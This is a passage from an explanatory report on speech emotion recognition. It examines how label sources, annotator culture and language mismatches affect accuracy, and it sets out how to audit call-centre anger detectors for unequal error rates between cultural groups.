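Corpora with different labels usually also differ in speakers and recording conditions, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of the labels. Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026), in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, avoided this problem by using Emozionalmente, an Italian corpus that labels each clip with both the emotion the speaker acted and the emotions listeners chose. Its 431 speakers acted six emotions and a neutral state in 6,902 clips, and each clip then received exactly five votes from a pool of 829 listeners.

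Single votes matched the intended emotion 66% of the time. When Giordano and colleagues took the most common of the five votes for each clip, the match rose to 79%, because a majority often outvotes one person's mistake. The most common vote was correct for 92% of neutral clips and 67% of fearful ones. All five listeners agreed on 1,792 clips, and they chose the intended emotion every time.

Giordano and colleagues then trained small classifiers on top of three pretrained speech models, which they left unchanged. The best classifier trained and tested on the intended labels reached a UAR of 0.825, while the best one trained and tested on the listeners' most common vote reached 0.746.

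The two classifiers predicted different things, so comparing their results doesn't show that intended labels train better systems. The next table shows how well all the classifiers predicted the listeners' votes. Each figure is an average over nine combinations of speech model and classifier.

| Labels used in training | UAR against the most common vote | Brier score against all five votes |
|---|---|---|
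| Intended emotion | 0.739 | 0.272 |
| Most common vote | 0.731 | 0.236 |
| Proportions of all five votes | 0.736 | 0.162 |

Once the test labels are the same, the training labels make almost no difference to UAR. They do affect the Brier score, which measures how far the system's probabilities are from the listeners' votes, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier}=\sum_{c}(q_c-p_c)^2$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of listeners who chose emotion $c$ and $q_c$ is the probability that the system gives it. Suppose three listeners hear anger in a clip and two hear no emotion. A system that gives anger a probability of 100% has a Brier score of (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32, while one that gives anger 60% and no emotion 40% scores 0. UAR counts both answers as equally correct, but a supervisor would probably treat a worker differently if the alert showed that two in five listeners would hear no emotion.

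The most common vote is also an unreliable standard when listeners disagree. About a tenth of the clips had tied votes, and Giordano and colleagues broke the ties using a fixed order of categories. Classifiers trained on the most common vote predicted it for 92% of the test clips on which listeners were unanimous, but for only 48% of those with tied votes.

The two best scores differ by 0.079 even though the speakers and recordings are the same. So if a system scores that much lower on an American corpus with perceived labels than on a German one with intended labels, the labels alone might account for the gap, without any effect of culture.

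### When the annotators come from another culture

In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of bias in speech software, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) warn that annotators' culture and expectations affect how they label the emotions they hear, and that developers then treat those labels as the truth.

MSP-Podcast shows how this could happen. Its 1.4 million annotations come from 13,280 people, but 75 students at the University of Texas at Dallas supplied 66% of the annotations. The students replaced online workers after the team found signs of bots and batches in which every clip was labelled "happy". The students may well come from many backgrounds, but the annotator information Busso and colleagues say they release is age and gender.

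The team sent each student a weekly report comparing their agreement with the other students'. Students who fell below a threshold had to relabel some of the clips on which they had disagreed with the others, and then saw what the others had chosen. The team also discarded the work of 430 online annotators because their agreement was too low.

Some check of this kind was clearly necessary, but low agreement doesn't show whether an annotator is careless or knows a speaking style that the others misread. Suppose one of 15 students grew up among people who talk brightly to strangers, and the others heard that style as anger. Retraining would teach that student to hear anger too. Agreement would rise, but the labels for those speakers would get worse. Busso and colleagues' account doesn't show whether this ever happened.

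A study of written language suggests that annotators' backgrounds do matter. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compared how members of the African American English-speaking community and outsiders labeled emotions in a sample of 875 tweets. The community annotators marked more emotion regardless of how much dialect a tweet contained, except that outsiders saw more disgust in tweets with a lot of dialect. The study didn't directly test judgments of tone of voice, because the annotators read text, but it shows that outsiders may read too little emotion into what people say, not only too much.

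An invented example shows how a system can score well anyway. Two groups, one from the call-centre worker's community and one from outside it, label 100 clips of people from that community. They disagree about 24 clips, in which the speaker uses a bright, carrying voice. A developer trains a system on labels the outsiders gave to other recordings, then runs it on these clips.

| Community annotators hear | Outside annotators hear | Clips | Clips the system marks as angry |
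|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Anger | 20 | 19 |
| No anger | Anger | 24 | 21 |
| No anger | No anger | 56 | 4 |

By the outsiders' labels, 44 clips are angry, and the system detects 40 of them. It also marks 4 of the other 56 as angry, so its UAR is 92% and its false positive rate is 7%. By the community's labels, only 20 clips are angry, and the system detects 19 of them but also marks 25 of the other 80 as angry. Its UAR drops to 82%, which might still look acceptable, but its false positive rate rises to 31%.

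A developer who has only the outsiders' labels will never see the second set of figures. Adding a few annotators from the community would not be enough if the developer kept only the majority vote. On a panel of three outsiders and two community members, each disputed clip would get three votes for anger and two against, so its label would still be "angry".

Keeping the proportions of votes would show that annotators disagreed, but not why. The same 3–2 split could come from cultural differences or from five similar people who found the clip difficult. Giordano and colleagues therefore recommend recording which annotator cast each vote, although their own data did not let them use this information to separate cultural from individual disagreement. A developer would also need to know each annotator's background.

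The community's labels still record the emotion that listeners perceive, and they can be wrong about a particular speaker. Liang's listeners identified the intended emotion only 45% of the time in voices from their own culture. The community's labels are the better standard for this worker mainly because the worker learned to speak among people who hear voices as the labelers do.

### Predicting one listener at a time

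A developer can model each annotator separately instead of averaging the ratings. In *More Similar than Dissimilar*, Tavernor and Mower Provost (2025) trained a system with a separate output for each of 1,998 MSP-Podcast annotators. The system used both the sound and the words of a clip to estimate how each annotator would rate its arousal and valence.

The researchers then tried to predict the ratings of new annotators from three other corpora. For each new annotator, the system used a small sample of clips to find the MSP-Podcast annotator whose predicted ratings were closest to the new annotator's actual ratings. Without further training, it then used the ratings it predicted for that MSP-Podcast annotator as its predictions for the new annotator on unseen clips.

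This matching predicted arousal better than a system trained on average ratings. The CCC between predicted and actual individual ratings rose from 0.475 to 0.520 on IEMOCAP, from 0.320 to 0.415 on a second acted corpus, MSP-Improv, and from 0.258 to 0.367 on MuSE, which contains monologues by college students. Assigning annotators at random gave worse results on all three. Matching also improved valence predictions, although a system retrained on the new data did better still on the two acted corpora.

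On MuSE, the matched system predicted individual arousal ratings slightly better than the true average of all the annotators' ratings did (0.367 against 0.352). An average can evidently be a poor description of what any one listener hears. The method usually needed only 15 to 20 ratings from a new annotator.

Tavernor and Mower Provost matched individuals and did not test whether their method works across cultures, so it is unclear whether it could adapt a system to listeners from the call-centre worker's community. The method can find a good match only if somebody among the 1,998 already hears voices in a similar way. It also leaves the speech recordings unchanged, so it can't add ways of expressing anger that the system has never encountered.

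### Can any label show what a person feels?

Some critics object to the emotion categories themselves, whoever assigns them. Larsen, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing*, argue that categories such as "happy" and "angry" hide how mixed and changeable emotions are. They found that IEMOCAP clips with the same emotion category had widely varying ratings for arousal, valence and dominance. They therefore want researchers to use continuous dimensions instead.

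One of Larsen and colleagues' arguments, that emotion appears differently in words, voices and faces, is weaker than it looks. Their evidence comes from running three ready-made models on IEMOCAP, one each for text, sound and faces. All three agreed on only 4% of the utterances, and each gave a different label on 54%. But three models picking at random from seven labels would all agree 2% of the time and all differ 61% of the time. Results this close to chance may just mean that the models worked badly on these recordings.

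Listeners still disagree when they rate emotion on dimensions instead of choosing categories. Busso and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.51 for valence, 0.44 for arousal and 0.39 for dominance. An arousal score can represent a slightly annoyed voice better than a choice between "angry" and "neutral", but it still comes from people's impressions.

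The more serious objection is that no label based on a voice, whether a category or a number, validly shows what the speaker feels. In the best-known version, which concerns faces, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues argued in 2019 that a scowl is not a reliable sign of anger, because people are often angry without scowling and scowl for other reasons. Voices might be more informative than faces, so the same conclusion doesn't automatically apply to them. But the training data can't be used to refute the objection, because the labels in the five corpora in the first table record, at best, the emotion an actor was performing or the one that raters perceived. A system could reproduce those labels perfectly without detecting what anyone felt.

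Even if the objection is right, the software can still be useful if its developers claim only that it predicts what emotion listeners hear. Researchers can test that claim by playing the same clips to new listeners and comparing their answers with the software's predictions. Giordano and colleagues propose reporting rules that fit this aim: developers should state whether they are predicting an intended or a perceived emotion, how many people voted, how the votes were combined and how far the voters agreed.

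The developer should also specify whose perceptions the labels are meant to represent, which depends on the system's purpose. If a call centre wants to know how its workers come across to customers, it needs labels from people like the customers, even if the workers' own community would reject those labels. An anger score of 0.8 would then mean that customers are likely to hear anger, and the company might respond by offering advice about tone. The score would not be evidence that the worker had lost their temper, so a supervisor who disciplined the worker for doing so would be relying on a judgement the system was not trained to make.

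## How much accuracy is lost in another language or culture

The third premise is that software loses accuracy with people whose culture is missing from its training data. Researchers can measure the loss with the same crossed design they use for listeners. They train one model on recordings from culture A and another on recordings from culture B, then test both on recordings from both cultures.

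### A crossed test in Mandarin and German

Geng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages*, ran this test in Mandarin and German, and also played clips from the same corpora to people. Ten speakers recorded the Mandarin clips and a single professional actor recorded the German ones. Each model started from a version of wav2vec 2.0 pretrained on its own language, then learned to classify clips as angry, happy, neutral or sad, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The listeners were six Chinese people who had never learned German and six Germans who had never learned Chinese. The percentages of correct answers were as follows.

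| | Mandarin speech | German speech |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese listeners | 79.5 | 73.3 |
| German listeners | 82.6 | 91.7 |
| Model trained on Mandarin | 91.4 | 62.8 |
| Model trained on German | 52.2 | 98.9 |

On average, the listeners scored about 8 points higher in their own language than in the other, and the models scored about 38 points higher. A one-way comparison would have been misleading, because the German listeners scored higher than the Chinese listeners even in Mandarin.

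The figure for people is based on only 12 listeners, and the figure for models is probably too high. Geng and colleagues picked the test clips at random, so the models could train on other clips by the same speakers. All the German clips came from one man, so a model could score 98.9% by learning how he sounds when angry, while the listeners had no such practice. Some of the 38 points were therefore lost because the speakers were unfamiliar, and a model would also lose accuracy when switching from one German actor to another.

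Geng and colleagues also trained each model on labelled recordings in the other language, which helps separate the effects of pretraining and labelled data. The model pretrained on Mandarin got 98.5% of the German clips right after training on German labels, compared with 62.8% after training on Mandarin ones. The model pretrained on German got 84.2% of the Mandarin clips right after training on Mandarin labels, compared with 52.2% after training on German ones. Changing only the language of the labelled recordings changed accuracy by 32 to 36 points, while changing only the pretraining language changed it by less than 1 point for German and 7 for Mandarin.

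One of the mistakes probably reflects a difference in how the speakers sound. The model trained on Mandarin often labelled happy German clips as neutral, and so did the Chinese listeners, who had not trained on any of the recordings. But there was only one German actor, so nobody can tell whether Germans in general sound like this when they are happy or only he does. Geng and colleagues suggest that he may be introverted.

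### What else changes between two corpora

A crossed test measures the total benefit $d$ of training and testing on matching recordings. But two clips from one corpus match in many ways besides culture:

$$d=d_{\text{culture}}+d_{\text{language}}+d_{\text{words}}+d_{\text{corpus}}$$

The last term covers everything specific to a recording project. To measure the first term alone, researchers must keep everything else the same in both sets of recordings.

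| What differs | How it can lower the score | How to hold it constant |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Pitch and rhythm do different jobs in different languages | Record people from several cultures speaking one language |
| Words | The model relies on words that are no use to it in the other language | Give everyone the same neutral sentences |
| Recording | Microphones, rooms and phone lines change the sound | Use the same equipment everywhere |
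| Kind of speech | Actors exaggerate cues that are faint in natural speech | Set everyone the same task |
| Labels | One corpus has intended labels and the other perceived ones, or the raters differ | Have the same mixed panel label every clip |
| Speakers | The model has trained on the voices in one test set | Keep test speakers out of the training data |
| Mix of emotions | The model learns which labels are common | Use equal numbers of clips per emotion |

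Buitrago, Pareras and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Lingual Transfer in Paralinguistic Speech Tasks*, controlled much of this. They used recordings in 44 languages from Common Voice, a Mozilla project that collects speech in a uniform way. They trained the same pretrained model each time, on equal numbers of clips and speakers, and averaged ten runs. Their measure compares the benefit of adding clips in a foreign language $j$ with the benefit of adding as many clips in the local language $i$:

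$$T_{ij}=\frac{P_i(D_i+D_j)-P_i(D_i)}{P_i(D_i+D'_i)-P_i(D_i)}$$

Here $P_i$ is the model's score on language $i$, $D_i$ and $D'_i$ are separate sets of clips in that language, and $D_j$ is a set in the foreign language $j$. Suppose extra local clips would raise the score from 0.60 to 0.70, and foreign clips raise it to 0.65. Then $T_{ij}$ is 0.5, meaning the foreign clips improve the score half as much as local clips would.

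Buitrago and colleagues applied the measure to two tasks that don't involve emotion. For recognising a speaker's gender, nearly every value was positive and most were close to 1, so language hardly mattered. For checking whether two clips came from the same person, only 9% of the values were positive, which means that adding speech in another language usually made the system worse. Rules about showing emotion can hardly explain this, so a language mismatch alone seems able to reduce accuracy, even in a task that doesn't depend on what people say. The researchers acknowledge that some of the loss may come from the method. A model that learns to tell speakers apart in two languages might do so partly by telling the languages apart, which doesn't help when everyone in the test speaks the same one.

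Emphasis is a closer parallel to emotion, since speakers also convey it through prosody. According to *Do Speech Emphasis Models Generalize across Languages and Emotions?* (2026), models that detect emphasis work almost as well in a related language as in the one they were trained on, but much worse when moved between Chinese and the Romance or Germanic languages. In Chinese, pitch distinguishes words as well as marking emphasis. An emotion-recognition system that relies on pitch could fail in Mandarin for the same reason, even if Chinese and European speakers showed anger in the same way.

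### Losses within English

A model's accuracy can vary widely between corpora in the same language. *EmoBox* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested ten pretrained speech models on 32 corpora in 14 languages. In the main part of the benchmark, each model was trained and tested within one corpus. The most successful model was the audio encoder of Whisper, a speech-transcription system. Its UAR was 99% on one acted English corpus but 22% on MSP-Podcast, which is also in English. It was 58% and 77% on two acted Italian corpora, and 97% on an Amharic one. A low score on one corpus is therefore poor evidence that the language is hard for the model.

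Ma and colleagues also trained the models on one English corpus and tested them on another, using four corpora: IEMOCAP, the sitcom corpus MELD, RAVDESS, and SAVEE, which contains recordings of four British men. Each test set had 240 clips, divided equally among four emotions. Whisper's accuracy averaged 47% across the 12 pairings of different corpora, compared with 25% for guessing. After training on MELD, it classified 46% of the IEMOCAP clips correctly. After training on IEMOCAP itself, its UAR was 74%. Both corpora consist mainly of American actors speaking English, so a model can lose 27 points with no change of language and little change of culture.

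The real loss may be even larger. For the tests between corpora, Ma and colleagues kept only clips for which another emotion model's prediction matched the label, and those clips are probably easier to classify than average.

Zhang and colleagues later moved a speech language model between the same two corpora and found almost no loss. In their VoxEmo benchmark, Qwen2-Audio had a macro F1 of 82.4% on IEMOCAP after training on IEMOCAP and 81.6% after training on MELD. Across every combination of four English corpora, the model averaged 60.5% when the training and test corpora were the same and 54.1% when they differed, a loss of about 6 points. It did better on MSP-Podcast after training on MELD than after training on MSP-Podcast itself.

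Qwen2-Audio may handle unfamiliar recordings better because it is a much larger model, it can use the words spoken, and researchers can list the possible labels in its prompt. But it may also have trained on some of the test clips. Either way, the loss depends on the model as well as the recordings, so a call centre can't use one system's figure to predict how much accuracy another will lose.

Zhang and colleagues also ran Qwen2-Audio on all 35 of their corpora without extra training. With the best of five prompts, its macro F1 was 66% on CREMA-D, an acted English corpus, and 22% on an Italian corpus. Language may not explain this gap, since the model scored 71% on a German corpus and 7% on another English one. After training on the Italian corpus, it scored 75% there, so it could evidently process Italian speech well enough to recognise the emotions once it had labelled examples.

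### An English model in Taiwan

*How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, by Dániel Halmai and Gábor Gosztolya, has the best-matched comparison for natural speech, using MSP-Podcast and its Taiwanese counterpart, BIIC-Podcast. They trained one copy of WavLM, a pretrained speech model, on 104 hours of English and another on 102 hours of Mandarin, and tested both on Mandarin. They then trained the English model further on 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 hours of the Mandarin recordings.

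Without any Mandarin training, the English model did a little worse than the Mandarin one. On the clips that Halmai and Gosztolya used to choose between versions of the models, its scores were generally 0.05 to 0.1 lower, and the gap was about as large for arousal as for valence. For dominance, the two models had almost the same CCC (0.293 and 0.307).

A modest amount of local speech closed the accuracy gap. The first two rows below give the CCC on the final Mandarin test set, averaged over five training runs. The last row gives the scores that *Usefulness of Emotional Prosody in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) reports for the system Wagner and colleagues trained and tested on English podcasts.

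| Model | Test speech | Arousal | Valence | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 102 hours of Mandarin | Mandarin | 0.554 | 0.271 | 0.087 |
| Trained on English, then adapted | Mandarin | 0.548 (10 hours) | 0.274 (20 hours) | 0.112 (10 hours) |
| Wagner and colleagues' system | English | 0.744 | 0.638 | 0.655 |

With 10 hours of Mandarin, the adapted English model matched the local model on arousal and beat it on dominance, but it needed 20 hours to match that model on valence. With only one or two hours, adapting the English model worked better on all three dimensions than training a new one from scratch.

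Valence scores can also lead people to overestimate a cultural gap. Suppose a company's system gets a CCC of 0.64 for valence on English podcasts but only about 0.2 when sold in Taiwan. The company might conclude that Taiwanese speakers express pleasure and displeasure in a way the system has never encountered. But a model trained on 102 hours of Taiwanese speech scores only 0.27, so most of the drop would remain even if the company had trained its system entirely on local recordings.

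It is unclear why the local model did so badly on valence. Halmai and Gosztolya suspect that WavLM is at a disadvantage because its pretraining data were mostly English, but they say this is hard to verify. The ratings may also be less reliable, because BIIC-Podcast generally has fewer raters per clip than MSP-Podcast. The local model scored close to zero on dominance, and the only explanation they offer for this is faulty labels.

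This experiment is only half of a crossed test, because neither model was tested on English. If MSP-Podcast is the better training corpus, its quality would partly offset the mismatch, and the loss of 0.05 to 0.1 would underestimate the effect of the mismatch. The adapted models were also trained on the same corpus that supplied the test clips. They could have learned its raters' habits and the sound of its recordings as well as how Taiwanese people speak, so their success doesn't show which of these the unadapted models lacked.

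### When the words give the answer

A model can also fail in a new language even when it interprets tone of voice correctly. Systems like the one Wagner and colleagues built estimate valence partly from the words, so they can give "that's wonderful" a high score even when someone says it in a flat voice. In a language whose words they can't process, they can use only the tone.

A follow-up experiment, *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge* (2022), tested this with synthetic speech in an emotionally neutral voice, varying only the text. Valence scores rose with positive wording, fell with negative wording, and changed when a sentence contained a negation. Words that strengthen or weaken a statement, such as "very" or "slightly", did not affect them. None of these changes to the text affected the arousal or dominance scores.

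In Halmai and Gosztolya's experiment, the initial losses for valence and arousal were about equal, even though one would expect valence to suffer more in a new language. The pretraining problem they suspect could explain this. If WavLM can't make much use of Mandarin words, the local model also had to predict valence mostly from tone, so the English model would lose little by comparison. The local model's low valence score fits this explanation, as does the extra local speech that the English model needed for valence.

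A system can also make errors by relying on words. In many acted corpora, the actors say the same sentences in every emotion, so the text doesn't indicate which emotion is being expressed. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio to transcribe such clips before labelling them, its scores fell on 22 of the 28 acted corpora, by as much as 47 points. Similarly, when the call-centre worker has to tell customers that their parcels will be late, a system that relies on words may give the sentence a low valence score however kindly the worker says it.

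Researchers can separate the two causes by repeating the synthetic-speech experiment in the new language. If valence scores change with the wording in English but not in Mandarin, the system has lost a source of information unrelated to how Chinese speakers sound. Researchers can also test the system on sentences with neutral wording. If accuracy still drops, differences in prosody become a more likely explanation.

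### Ways to recover the loss

The simplest remedy is to collect labelled speech from the people the system will be used on, and this works well if there is enough speech. Training on local recordings raised Qwen2-Audio's macro F1 on the Amharic corpus from 39% to 84%. But when Zhang and colleagues compared the trained model with the best EmoBox results, it did better on 7 of the 11 corpora with at least 5,000 clips and on none of the 9 with fewer than 1,000.

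Adapting an existing model takes much less local speech than training a new one, but labelling 10 hours is still a lot of work. In BIIC-Podcast, 10 hours is 4,873 clips, which means roughly 15,000 to 24,000 individual judgements with three to five raters per clip. Halmai and Gosztolya's results suggest that two hours may be enough if the model only needs to predict arousal.

Another approach is to look for sounds that convey emotion similarly in both languages. *Speaker Style-Aware Phoneme Anchoring for Improved Cross-Lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* does this with vowels that English and Mandarin share. The method first groups speakers from both languages who express a given emotion in a similar style. During training, it makes the model's numerical description of a vowel in an angry clip, for example, more like that of the same vowel in another angry clip by a speaker from the same group,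 and less like that of the same vowel in a clip with a different emotion. The aim is for the model to represent anger the same way in both languages.

The researchers tested the method on the two podcast corpora, using four emotions, and compared it with three other methods. The figures are UARs in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | English to Mandarin | Mandarin to English |
|---|---|---|
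| Combining several models | 53.9 | 52.9 |
| Learning from a few local examples | 54.9 | 53.4 |
| Aligning vowels only | 58.1 | 55.5 |
| Aligning vowels and speaker styles | 59.3 | 56.5 |

Aligning vowels helps, but accounting for speaker style adds only about one point, and the statistical evidence for that gain is weak. The results don't include a model trained and tested on the same language, so we can't tell what share of the loss the method recovers.

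The evidence that the vowels themselves carry emotion across languages is also thin. The researchers report that a vowel's descriptions in English and Mandarin are similar when both clips express the same emotion, with scores between 0.67 and 0.74. They don't report the similarity between clips with different emotions. An "ah" in an angry English clip might resemble an "ah" in an angry Mandarin clip just because they are the same vowel.

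Some researchers train systems without any recordings in the new language. *Learning Emotion-discriminative Representations for Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) trains a model on a few other languages, grouping clips that express the same emotion across languages and penalising the model for retaining information about who is speaking. The paper reports better results in unfamiliar languages, with fewer resources, than training on a very large collection. But the method can only find what the training languages have in common, so it is least likely to help where a culture expresses an emotion in its own way.

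Adaptation is the best-supported option for a call centre that can obtain recordings of its own workers. It is also the only one of these cheaper remedies that researchers have compared with a model trained fully on local speech. An adapted model will still reproduce the local raters' mistakes.

### How much of the loss is cultural

Accuracy often falls when a system moves to speakers from another language or culture, but most of these experiments can't show that culture caused the fall. Whisper lost 27 points between two corpora of American actors. A loss of that size between an American corpus and a Chinese one could therefore occur without any cultural effect, although culture might still have contributed.

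Researchers also cannot simply subtract the loss between two English corpora from the loss between English and Mandarin, because the loss from changing corpora differs for every pair of corpora and every model. For the same pair, it was 27 points with Whisper and less than 1 point with Qwen2-Audio, though the two results used different measures.

The five-nation experiment by Neiberg, Laukka and Elfenbein comes closer to isolating culture, because all the actors spoke English. Its 26% to 34% fall in recall is a reasonable rough estimate of how much culture and accent together lower an older system's recall on acted speech. The fall might be smaller for today's models, which are trained on far more speech, or larger if they rely on finer details of the voice.

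For natural speech, the most useful figure is the loss of 0.05 to 0.1 in Taiwan, but it combines the effects of culture, language and any remaining differences between the two podcast corpora. Culture might account for all of the loss or hardly any of it. The loss is small compared with the gap of 0.37 in valence between the English system on English and the local model on Mandarin.

A company with call centres in two countries could get a better answer from its own calls. If both offices serve customers in English, with the same headsets and the same kinds of enquiry, most of the loss caused by differences between corpora disappears. The company would need to have raters from both countries label the calls, train a model on each office's calls, and test both models on workers from each office who weren't in the training data. Any remaining loss would come mainly from culture and accent.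 To separate them, the company could compare workers who share an accent but learned different habits of talking to strangers, if it employs enough of them.

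## How to audit for unequal errors between cultural groups

An audit tests whether a system makes more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. The auditor tests one system, at the settings its customers use, on the people whose voices it will score. Cross-corpus tests are a poor substitute, because the drop in performance they measure depends heavily on which corpora the researchers chose.

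### What the psychology predicts

If vocal dialects affect machines as they affect listeners, errors should grow with the cultural distance between a speaker and the people in the training data. Laukka and Elfenbein found this pattern in human listeners, but there is little evidence for machines. *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge* (Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier competition in which entrants trained systems on recordings of Germans and tested them on Hungarians. Every entrant's results got worse, which fits the prediction, but one pair of countries can't show whether errors grow with distance.

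A distant culture may also simply be one that supplied little training data. For laughs, gasps and other nonverbal vocalisations, *A Hierarchical Regression Chain Framework for Affective Vocal Burst Recognition* (2023) reports a CCC of 0.65 for South Africa, 0.61 for China and 0.59 for Venezuela. South Africa also supplied the most training data of the three, and Venezuela the least. Auditors have good reason to test culturally distant groups, but that does not justify skipping closer ones.

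Psychological research also predicts that performance will drop more for valence than for arousal, especially in systems that rely on words to judge valence. The evidence is mixed, since the English model tested in Taiwan initially lost about as much performance on arousal as on valence.

*Testing Correctness, Fairness, and Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition Models* (Derington, Wierstorf and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to tell when the prediction should hold. It extended the earlier test with neutrally spoken synthetic sentences to eight languages and eleven emotion models. With English sentences, WavLM's average valence score fell by 0.12 when the words were negative and rose by 0.13 when they were positive. A version of wav2vec 2.0 pretrained on 128 languages hardly reacted to the words, but it was also much worse at predicting valence, with an average CCC of 0.30 compared with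 0.51 for WavLM. A system that ignores words can't become less accurate in a new language by losing the information they carry, so the auditor should find out early whether the system uses them.

Wide variation within each group is the best supported of these predictions. In the 24 corpora that van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri combined, individual differences contributed more to the model's predictions than culture did. *EMOVOME* (2024) also summarises earlier work in which different pretrained models largely agreed on which speakers were hard to score. A group's average may therefore describe few of its members, so an auditor needs many speakers as well as many recordings.

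### Pinning down the claim and finding the speakers

The auditor first needs the supplier to state whether an anger score describes what the worker felt, what the worker meant to convey, or how the worker sounded. If it describes how the worker sounded, the supplier also needs to say to which listeners. To count false alerts, the auditor also needs to know what score triggers an alert.

The next step is to sample speakers from the people whose voices the system will score. Teye, Missah and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, wanted to build a system suited to Ghanaian users and added 1,000 local face images to their data. But the speech came from four existing collections of acted English, so the high accuracy they report is no evidence that the system recognises emotion in Ghanaian voices.

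Speakers should describe their own backgrounds, because an auditor who guesses culture from accent will confuse the two. In *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe a dataset for testing transcription. They paid 593 people in the United States to record voice commands and report their age, gender, ethnicity and region, and whether they considered themselves native English speakers. For an audit of emotion recognition, it would help to ask where people grew up and which languages they spoke there.

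The auditor should draw calls at random, including those the system did not flag. Checking only flagged calls would show how many alerts were wrong, but not how many angry calls the system missed or what share of calm calls it flags.

The calls also need to come from similar equipment. Lin and colleagues note that phone-line compression degrades women's speech more than men's. Noise can matter even more. When Derington and colleagues added white noise 20 decibels quieter than the speech, one model changed its answer on a third of the clips it had called angry. Adding a cough made it relabel 37% of its neutral clips as happy. If one office is noisier than another, the system could miss more anger there, whatever the workers' culture.

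### Labels from the speakers' own community

People from each speaker's community should then label the calls without seeing the system's scores. Outsiders' labels can't replace theirs, even if the outsiders agree with one another. In *The Importance of Socio-Cultural Differences for Annotating and Detecting the Affective States* (2019), experts in the United States agreed with one another about students' emotional states, but agreed "fairly poorly" with experts in Turkey. That study wasn't about voices, but the same could happen if a panel of American students labeled calls from Manila.

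Separate panels for each community create a different problem, because one panel may be quicker than the other to label a call angry. If both panels label both groups' calls, the auditor can see how much the results depend on the panel. The main comparison would still use each panel's labels for its own community's calls, or customers' labels if the supplier claims to predict what customers hear.

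Next, the auditor measures how well the local listeners agree with one another. Mistaken labels can make a good system look bad, especially when the emotion is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 calls are angry, and a system detects 40 of them while wrongly flagging 4% of the rest. If the listeners mistakenly mark 50 calm calls as angry, 100 calls will be labeled angry, and the system will have flagged 42 of them (the 40 real ones and 2 of the 50 mistakes). Its measured detection rate drops from 80% to 42%, although the system hasn't changed. If listeners make such mistakes more often for one group, the audit will show a gap even if the system treats both groups alike.

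Listeners can also provide a benchmark. Derington and colleagues suggest basing pass marks on how well a typical human rater does. An auditor could compare one local listener with the majority of the others, then compare the system with the same majority. If the listener hears anger in 3% of the calls that the others consider calm, and the system labels 10% of them angry, the system is clearly worse than a person from that community. If the listener hears it in 9%, the calls are probably just ambiguous. It also helps to ask listeners to flag poor recordings. Listeners did this with every judgement when they labelled the Italian corpus that Giordano and colleagues used.

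### Comparing errors by group and emotion

The last step is to count the system's errors against those labels, separately for each group and emotion. In an invented example, an auditor has 1,000 calls from each of two groups, and the caller is truly angry in 50 of each group's calls.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Angry calls detected | 40 of 50 (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Other calls flagged as angry | 38 of 950 (4%) | 95 of 950 (10%) |
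| Total flags | 78 | 125 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 51% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 95.2% | 88.5% |

A program that never flagged anyone would be right 95% of the time, so a supplier could mislead buyers by truthfully advertising that the system is right about nearly nine in ten of group B's calls. The 7-point difference in accuracy between the groups also doesn't show that group B gets 95 false flags, compared with 38 for group A. About half of group A's flags are correct, compared with a quarter of group B's. The system also misses 20 angry calls in group B and 10 in group A. Raising the alert threshold would reduce the false flags but increase the number of missed calls.

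The share of flags that are correct depends on how common anger is, as well as on the system. Suppose the system detected 80% of angry calls and wrongly flagged 4% of the rest in both groups, but only 10 of group B's 1,000 calls were angry. It would correctly flag 8 of them and wrongly flag about 40 others, so only 17% of group B's flags would be correct, compared with 51% for group A. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) cites proofs that if an event is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect system can't both give scores that mean the same thing for the two groups and have equal error rates.

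An auditor should report both the false positive rate, which is the risk that a calm worker will be flagged, and the share of flags that are correct, which a supervisor can use to judge how far to trust an alert.

Some common fairness measures would not detect the problem. Demographic parity, for example, only requires the system to flag the same share of each group's calls. Here the shares are 7.8% and 12.5%. If the system flagged 78 calls in each group, the shares would be equal, even if 40 of group A's flags were correct and only 10 of group B's were.

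Averaging over emotions can also hide a gap for one emotion. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (Pang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the average gap in false positive rates over seven emotion categories. In the example, the gap for anger is 6 points. If the other six categories had no gap, the average would be less than 1 point, and a reader would have no reason to suspect a problem with anger.

### How many clips and how many people

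With few recordings, a gap between 4% and 10% could easily be due to chance. The usual standard is a test at the 5% level with 80% power. This means that if there were no real gap, the test would find one 5% of the time, and if the gap were as large as expected, it would find it 80% of the time. For false positive rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of non-angry clips needed from each group is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\times(0.0384+0.09)}{0.0036}\approx 280$$

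The formula assumes that every clip comes from a different person. Ten clips from one person are less informative than ten clips from ten people, because a system that misjudges someone's normal voice once will probably do so again. If each speaker supplies $m$ clips and errors on the same speaker's clips have a correlation of $\rho$, the auditor must multiply $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With ten clips per speaker and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 2.8.

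| Clips per speaker | Clips needed per group | Speakers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 | 280 |
| 10 | about 780 | about 78 |
| 50 | about 3,020 | about 60 |
| 200 | about 11,420 | about 57 |

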